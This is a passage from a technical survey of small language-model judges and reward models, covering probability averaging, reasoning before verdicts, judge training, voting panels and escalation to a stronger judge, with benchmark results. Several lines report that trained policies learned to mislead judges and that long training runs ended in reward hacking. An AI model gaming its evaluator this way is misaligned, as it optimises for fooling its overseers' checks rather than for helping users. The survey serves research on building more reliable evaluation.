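For comparisons, the equivalent step is to average the probabilities from both orders before naming a winner. If an output gets 0.90 in slot A and 0.35 in slot B, the two text verdicts contradict each other, but the output still wins with an average of 0.625. Averaging first raised Llama 3.1 8B's RewardBench accuracy from 56.7% to 73.1% with a prompt that allowed ties, and from 68.9% to 74.2% with one that forced a choice. The two-order filter would drop the contradictory pairs, whereas averaging gives them labels that are right more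 often than chance.

When this judge wrote a brief explanation before its verdict, its accuracy at comparing outputs rose from 68.6% to 74.2%, but its accuracy at scoring them separately fell from 79.3% to 72.7%, with probabilities averaged in both cases. Wang, Zhang and Choi attribute the fall to a loss of nuance. Once the judge has written an argument for a score, it puts most of the probability on that score, so the mean is nearly the same as the mode. They advise having small judges score each output separately, without an explanation, and taking the mean.

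*TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) combines the mean with a 100-point scale instead of a 5-point one. For comparisons, it adds up the probabilities of a win, a tie and a loss over both orders. With Llama 3.1 8B as judge, this raised agreement with human-checked verdicts from 75.7% to 81.7% and reduced the share of four-output groups with inconsistent preferences from 20.3% to 3.8%.

The drop in inconsistency is less impressive than it looks, because most of the inconsistencies involved ties, such as A tying with B and B with C while A beat C. The baseline recorded a tie whenever its verdicts in the two presentation orders contradicted each other. A method that rarely declares ties automatically avoids most inconsistencies of this kind.

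### Reasoning before the verdict

Llama 3.1 8B has no special training in reasoning, and its explanations in those tests were short. Newer models such as Alibaba's Qwen3 can think at length before they answer, and the user can switch this off. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) compared three small Qwen3 models with thinking on and off, using RewardBench with each pair shown in both orders. The non-thinking versions were also tested with several kinds of help. The table shows the unweighted average accuracy over the four categories. The last column gives the number of arithmetic operations the 4B judge needed, relative to the plain prompt.

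| Method | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B | Computation (4B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 51.9 | 67.6 | 79.1 | 1.0 |
| Vote over repeated verdicts | 53.8 | 68.1 | 80.0 | 3.0 |
| Seven worked examples | 56.4 | 71.8 | 83.6 | 8.2 |
| Rubric | 52.9 | 71.2 | 84.0 | 1.3 |
| Reference answer | 50.7 | 70.9 | 85.3 | 1.4 |
| Thinking | 62.0 | 77.9 | 89.7 | 1.8 |

Thinking gave the highest average score at every model size. For the 4B judge, the largest gains were on Reasoning (77% to 96%) and Chat Hard (60% to 79%), so thinking helps with misleading answers in a way that averaging probabilities doesn't. It also made the 4B judge less sensitive to the order of the answers, raising the share of pairs that got the same verdict in both orders from 83% to 91%.

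Safety was the exception, with a rubric bringing the 4B judge to 95%, compared with 88% for thinking. The rubrics described what a good refusal contains and penalised refusing harmless requests. To tell whether an answer breaks a policy, a judge has to be given the policy, because it can't work it out by thinking harder. The 0.6B judge stayed below 50% on both Safety and Chat Hard even with thinking, so a judge can be too small for thinking to make it reliable.

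In the computation column, the 1.4 for reference answers excludes the computation Claude 3.5 Sonnet used to write them. The 8.2 for worked examples is probably too high for a real run, because serving software can process a shared opening once and reuse the result for every pair.

The figure of 1.8 greatly underestimates the time needed for thinking, because a graphics processor reads a prompt's tokens in parallel but has to write reasoning tokens one after another. *FairJudge* reports that an 8B judge on a single consumer graphics card took 16 minutes 52 seconds to judge 1,000 cases with written reasoning and 1 minute 19 seconds with the verdict alone. At those rates, 100,000 pairs would take about 28 hours instead of a little over 2.

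A model trained to reason isn't necessarily a better judge. In *TrustJudge*, a version of Llama 8B that learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's outputs had inconsistent preferences in 45% of four-output groups, more than twice the rate of the ordinary Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Wang, Song and colleagues suspect that heavy training on mathematics weakened its ability to judge. In the long training runs described earlier, policies learned to mislead even judges that reasoned well.

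### Training on the judge's own reasoning

J1, the trained judge described earlier, learned from rewards for correct verdicts. *Generative Reward Models* (Mahan, Phung and colleagues, 2024) had earlier used DPO for the same purpose. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct wrote an explanation and a verdict for pairs of outputs with known preferences. Explanations that led to the correct verdict were labeled as chosen, and those that led to the wrong one as rejected. DPO on these pairs of explanations raised accuracy from 67.8% to 73.9% on held-out UltraFeedback pairs and from 77.8% to 81.9% on RewardBench.

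The judge also needed to train on explanations that had led to wrong verdicts. When it trained only on those that had led to right ones, its accuracy on UltraFeedback stayed at 67.4%. Another variant, which wrote its explanations after seeing the right answer, did as well as the DPO-trained judge on UltraFeedback but worse than the untrained model on RewardBench. Mahan and colleagues suggest that such explanations differ too much from what the judge would write by itself to help it with unfamiliar pairs.

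A reward model is more accurate than a reasoning judge on familiar pairs but can fail badly on new ones. After training on UltraInteract, a dataset of maths, code and logic problems, the reasoning judge was right on 90% of held-out pairs and the reward models on about 94%. On RewardBench's Reasoning pairs, the reasoning judge scored 87%, while an ordinary reward model did worse than guessing. Since a policy's outputs change during training, the judge's accuracy on unfamiliar pairs matters more than its accuracy on familiar ones.

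### Training on hundreds of thousands of judgments

*Atla Selene Mini* (2025) describes a larger-scale use of this approach, in which developers trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on 577,000 examples from 16 public datasets, covering comparisons, scores and yes-or-no questions. For each example, a model wrote one critique arguing for the correct judgment and another arguing for an incorrect one. The developers then used DPO to train the judge to prefer the first critique, with an extra loss term to keep that critique probable. About 30% of the training pairs contained only the judgment, so the judge also learned to answer without a critique.

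Training took 16 hours on eight H100 GPUs, or 128 GPU-hours, not counting the work of writing and filtering the critiques. This is a modest amount of compute for a judge that a developer can reuse in many runs. The trained judge also agreed more often with experts on medical conversations (74%, up from 64%) and financial questions (72%, up from 66%).

In *Direct Judgement Preference Optimization*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) used 680,000 examples to train judges with 8, 12 and 70 billion parameters. They used preference pairs to teach the judges to write useful critiques, reach correct verdicts and recognise what makes a response good or bad. Across seven benchmarks of paired outputs, even the 8B judge did better than GPT-4o.

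### Training against bias, and from written feedback

*FairJudge* (2026) trains a judge in three stages to correct particular faults. The judge first learns to follow a rubric from worked examples of judgments. DPO then teaches it to prefer judgments that ignore the outputs' order, length and formatting over judgments swayed by them. Finally, GRPO rewards the judge when its scores for two outputs agree with its direct comparison of them.

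Removing any stage of the method lowered agreement with human labels from 76.8% to between 74.1% and 75.7%. The judge's scores still agreed with its comparisons in only 65.5% of cases, up from 60.6% for the untrained model.

The table collects results for 8B judges before and after training. Figures are percentages of correct verdicts or agreement with the reference labels.

| Study | Starting model | Test | Before | After |
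|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahan and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | UltraFeedback | 67.8 | 73.9 |
| Mahan and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | RewardBench | 77.8 | 81.9 |
| *Atla Selene Mini* | Llama 3.1 8B | RewardBench | 75.0 | 89.1 |
| *Atla Selene Mini* | Llama 3.1 8B | EvalBiasBench (common biases) | 65.0 | 86.3 |
| *Atla Selene Mini* | Llama 3.1 8B | LFQA (long answers) | 73.0 | 68.8 |
| *FairJudge* | Qwen3-VL-8B | RewardBench | 82.1 | 84.8 |
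| *FairJudge* | Qwen3-VL-8B | PandaLM (human labels) | 69.6 | 76.8 |

The untrained Llama model's RewardBench score differs between studies because they used different prompts and because Mahan and colleagues took a vote over 32 verdicts. Selene Mini's large gain on RewardBench is therefore partly due to a lower starting point. Selene Mini also got worse at judging long answers, so broad training can still make a judge worse at something a developer needs.

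Training a judge on whether its verdicts are right or wrong has a weakness on subjective questions. When a verdict is wrong, the training signal doesn't show whether the judge used the wrong criterion or applied the right one badly. People who label preferences often write down their reasons, and *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (Hong, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses those reasons to train judges.

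One model serves as both teacher and student. The student judges a pair of outputs as usual. The teacher is also given a person's one- or two-sentence reason for preferring one output, and it computes its own next-token probabilities at each step of the student's judgment. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's, so the written reason influences every step.

Not every step is equally useful. Let $H$ be the entropy of the next-token probabilities, which is higher when they are more spread out. Hong and colleagues calculate

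$$\Delta H = H(\text{student}) - H(\text{teacher})$$

A large positive $\Delta H$ means the written reason made the model much more certain of the next word. In one example, the phrase "difficult to read" led the teacher to put almost all the probability on "Readability". Training on such positions may only teach the student a stock phrase. A negative value means the reason made the model spread probability over more alternatives. In another example, the student chose "Completeness" as its criterion, although the task asked for one or two sentences, and the teacher also gave some probability to "Precision" and "Focus". The method ignores the 70% of positions with the highest $\Delta H$ and trains on the rest.

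A 4B Qwen3 judge averaged 79.0% accuracy over RM-Bench and RewardBench 2, compared with 77.7% after training on every position and 76.1% after reinforcement learning on verdicts alone. It scored 78.0% instead of 68.9% on RM-Bench's chat questions. On RewardBench 2's maths questions it scored slightly lower, at 84.2% instead of 86.3%, probably because the criterion there is obvious and only careful checking helps.

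The method depends on reasons that identify what decided the choice. Hong and colleagues also found that, after they removed duplicates within each part of their dataset, HelpSteer3-Preference, 918 of about 1,553 validation examples appeared in the training data. A developer who tested a judge on that validation set without checking for this overlap would overestimate its accuracy.

### Several judges voting

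If judges made independent errors, a majority vote of three judges that are each right 65% of the time would be right 72% of the time, and a vote of nine would be right 83% of the time. Nine small models can still cost less to run than one very large one, and researchers have recommended panels of small, varied judges since 2024.

Judges on a panel often make the same mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that a panel of nine provided about as much information as 2.2 independent judges. Adding judges beyond five brought almost no benefit, and weighting the votes differently didn't help.

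A standard formula shows why panels level off so early. If any two judges' errors have a correlation of $\rho$, then $n$ votes are worth about

$$\frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent votes. With $\rho = 0.39$, nine judges are worth 2.2 votes, five are worth 2.0, and no number of judges is worth more than 2.6. Replacing a judge with a less similar one can therefore help more than adding several that resemble those already on the panel.

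Repeated votes from a single model overlap even more, because voting averages out the randomness in its replies but not its biases. With Mahan and colleagues' trained judge, a vote over 32 verdicts with explanations added 1.6 points on UltraFeedback and 3.8 on RewardBench, and took 32 times as much compute as a single verdict.

Agreement within a panel can also be misleading. *JuryProbe* (2026) studies cases where several judges miss the same factual error and all accept the answer. It estimates when a panel is at risk of this and checks the doubtful acceptances against evidence. Such shared errors can become common during training, as they did in Zhou's experiment with judges from three model families.

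### Sending uncertain pairs to a stronger judge

A strong judge may be affordable if it is used only for pairs that a small one can't settle. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) combined an 8B labeller with DeepSeek-R1 in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*. The labeller was a pairwise reward model, not a prompted judge, built by adding an output layer to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and training it on 6,766 human preferences.

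The obvious rule would be to send every pair on which the labeller is close to 50%. But a pair can be close because the outputs are equally good, in which case a stronger judge has little to add. Xu, Lu and colleagues wanted the pairs that differ from anything in the labeller's training data. They measured this with

$$u = \sqrt{1 + \lambda\,\phi^{\top}\Sigma\,\phi}$$

where $\phi$ describes the pair using the labeller's internal representation, $\lambda$ is a scaling factor, and $\Sigma$ is small in directions that the training data covered well. If $u$ is below a chosen threshold, the labeller decides. Above it, DeepSeek-R1 declares a win or a tie.

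On RewardBench, sending 24% of pairs to DeepSeek-R1 raised accuracy from 87.3% to 90.6%, while sending the same number of randomly chosen pairs gave 88.2%. DeepSeek-R1 alone scored 92.3%. On the harder RM-Bench, sending 44% raised accuracy from 68.0% to 81.9%, compared with 77.1% for randomly chosen pairs and 88.1% for DeepSeek-R1 alone.

Sending fewer pairs to DeepSeek-R1 did not reduce the time proportionally, because DeepSeek-R1 also took longer on uncertain pairs. On RewardBench, judging took 107 seconds with the labeller alone, 540 seconds when 24% of pairs went to DeepSeek-R1, and 1,113 seconds when all of them did.

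A zero-shot judge has no such measure of uncertainty, but a developer could send a stronger judge the pairs on which the small judge's verdict changes with the order of the outputs. Llama 3.1 8B does this on 48% of pairs in PPE Correctness. If DeepSeek-R1 were as accurate on those pairs as on the whole set (76.5%), overall accuracy would rise from about 54% to 67%. On another 21% of pairs, the small judge gives the same wrong verdict in both orders, so those errors would never reach DeepSeek-R1 and would stay in the labels. This rule would need almost half as many DeepSeek-R1 calls as using it for every pair.

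### Which remedies improved a trained policy?

Jayarao and colleagues evaluated thinking on fixed test sets, and *Generative Reward Models*, *Atla Selene Mini* and *FairJudge* evaluated their trained judges the same way. Wang, Zhang and Choi also used fixed test sets to compare the mean with the mode, and they list the lack of a test on a trained policy among their limitations. These results call for caution because, in earlier sections, more accurate judges sometimes produced worse policies.

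In *TrustJudge*, Wang, Song and colleagues ran DPO on two fine-tuned models, choosing pairs either by 5-point scores or by mean scores on a 100-point scale. The table gives win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

| Policy | Labels | Length-corrected win rate | Plain win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None (before DPO) | 11.2 | 8.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5-point scores | 19.1 | 20.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100-point means | 20.5 | 24.2 |
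| Qwen2.5 7B | None (before DPO) | 11.9 | 8.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 5-point scores | 16.8 | 15.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 100-point means | 18.5 | 18.8 |

The finer scores did better in all four comparisons, but the length-corrected gains of 1.4 and 1.7 points are small for a test with 805 questions. The uncorrected gains were about twice as large, so longer answers probably explain part of them. The results are still encouraging for a change that adds almost no overhead.

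Xu, Lu and colleagues tested escalation by training Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on about 20,000 prompts, with four outputs for each. They used RLOO, a reinforcement learning method similar to GRPO.

| Labels | Pairs sent to DeepSeek-R1 | Arena-Hard win rate | AlpacaEval 2, length-corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | – | 24.5 | 22.31 |
| 8B labeller alone | 0% | 28.1 | 25.40 |
| Uncertain pairs sent | 6.6% | 28.9 | 26.28 |
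| Uncertain pairs sent | 18.3% | 29.8 | 26.45 |
| Random pairs sent | 6.4% | 26.5 | 25.70 |
| Random pairs sent | 17.5% | 28.5 | 25.98 |

The 8B labeller alone produced most of the improvement. Sending 18.3% of pairs (21,363 comparisons) to DeepSeek-R1 added 1.7 points on Arena-Hard and 1.1 on AlpacaEval. Sending random pairs at the lower rate gave a worse Arena-Hard result than sending none, although DeepSeek-R1's labels should have been better, so differences of a point or two may be chance. But choosing uncertain pairs beat choosing random ones at every threshold on both benchmarks, so a small real benefit is likely.

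Hong and colleagues tested training on written feedback in a setting between judging fixed pairs and training a policy. They had 30B judges pick the best of eight creative-writing outputs in a knockout tournament, and Claude Sonnet 5 compared the winners with reference answers. Outputs chosen by the judge trained on written reasons won 63.2% of these comparisons, versus 55.6% for the judge trained on verdicts alone. The judge trained on written reasons evidently picks better outputs from a fixed model, but the test did not include training a policy, which could adapt to the judge's mistakes.

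Two studies described earlier trained policies. Raychev and colleagues found a large benefit from training the judge, though the model that scored the results was the one the judge had learned to imitate. Yeh and Li got better policies by removing pairs when a panel of reward models disagreed with their labels.

Those two results and the escalation experiment don't show what happens in a long training run. Xu, Lu and colleagues' policies generated about 80,000 outputs, a fifteenth of the number in the 1,200-step runs that ended in reward hacking. As a policy's outputs become less like the labeller's training data, the labeller should become less certain, and more pairs would go to the stronger judge. This escalation might delay reward hacking, but it would also make labelling more expensive.
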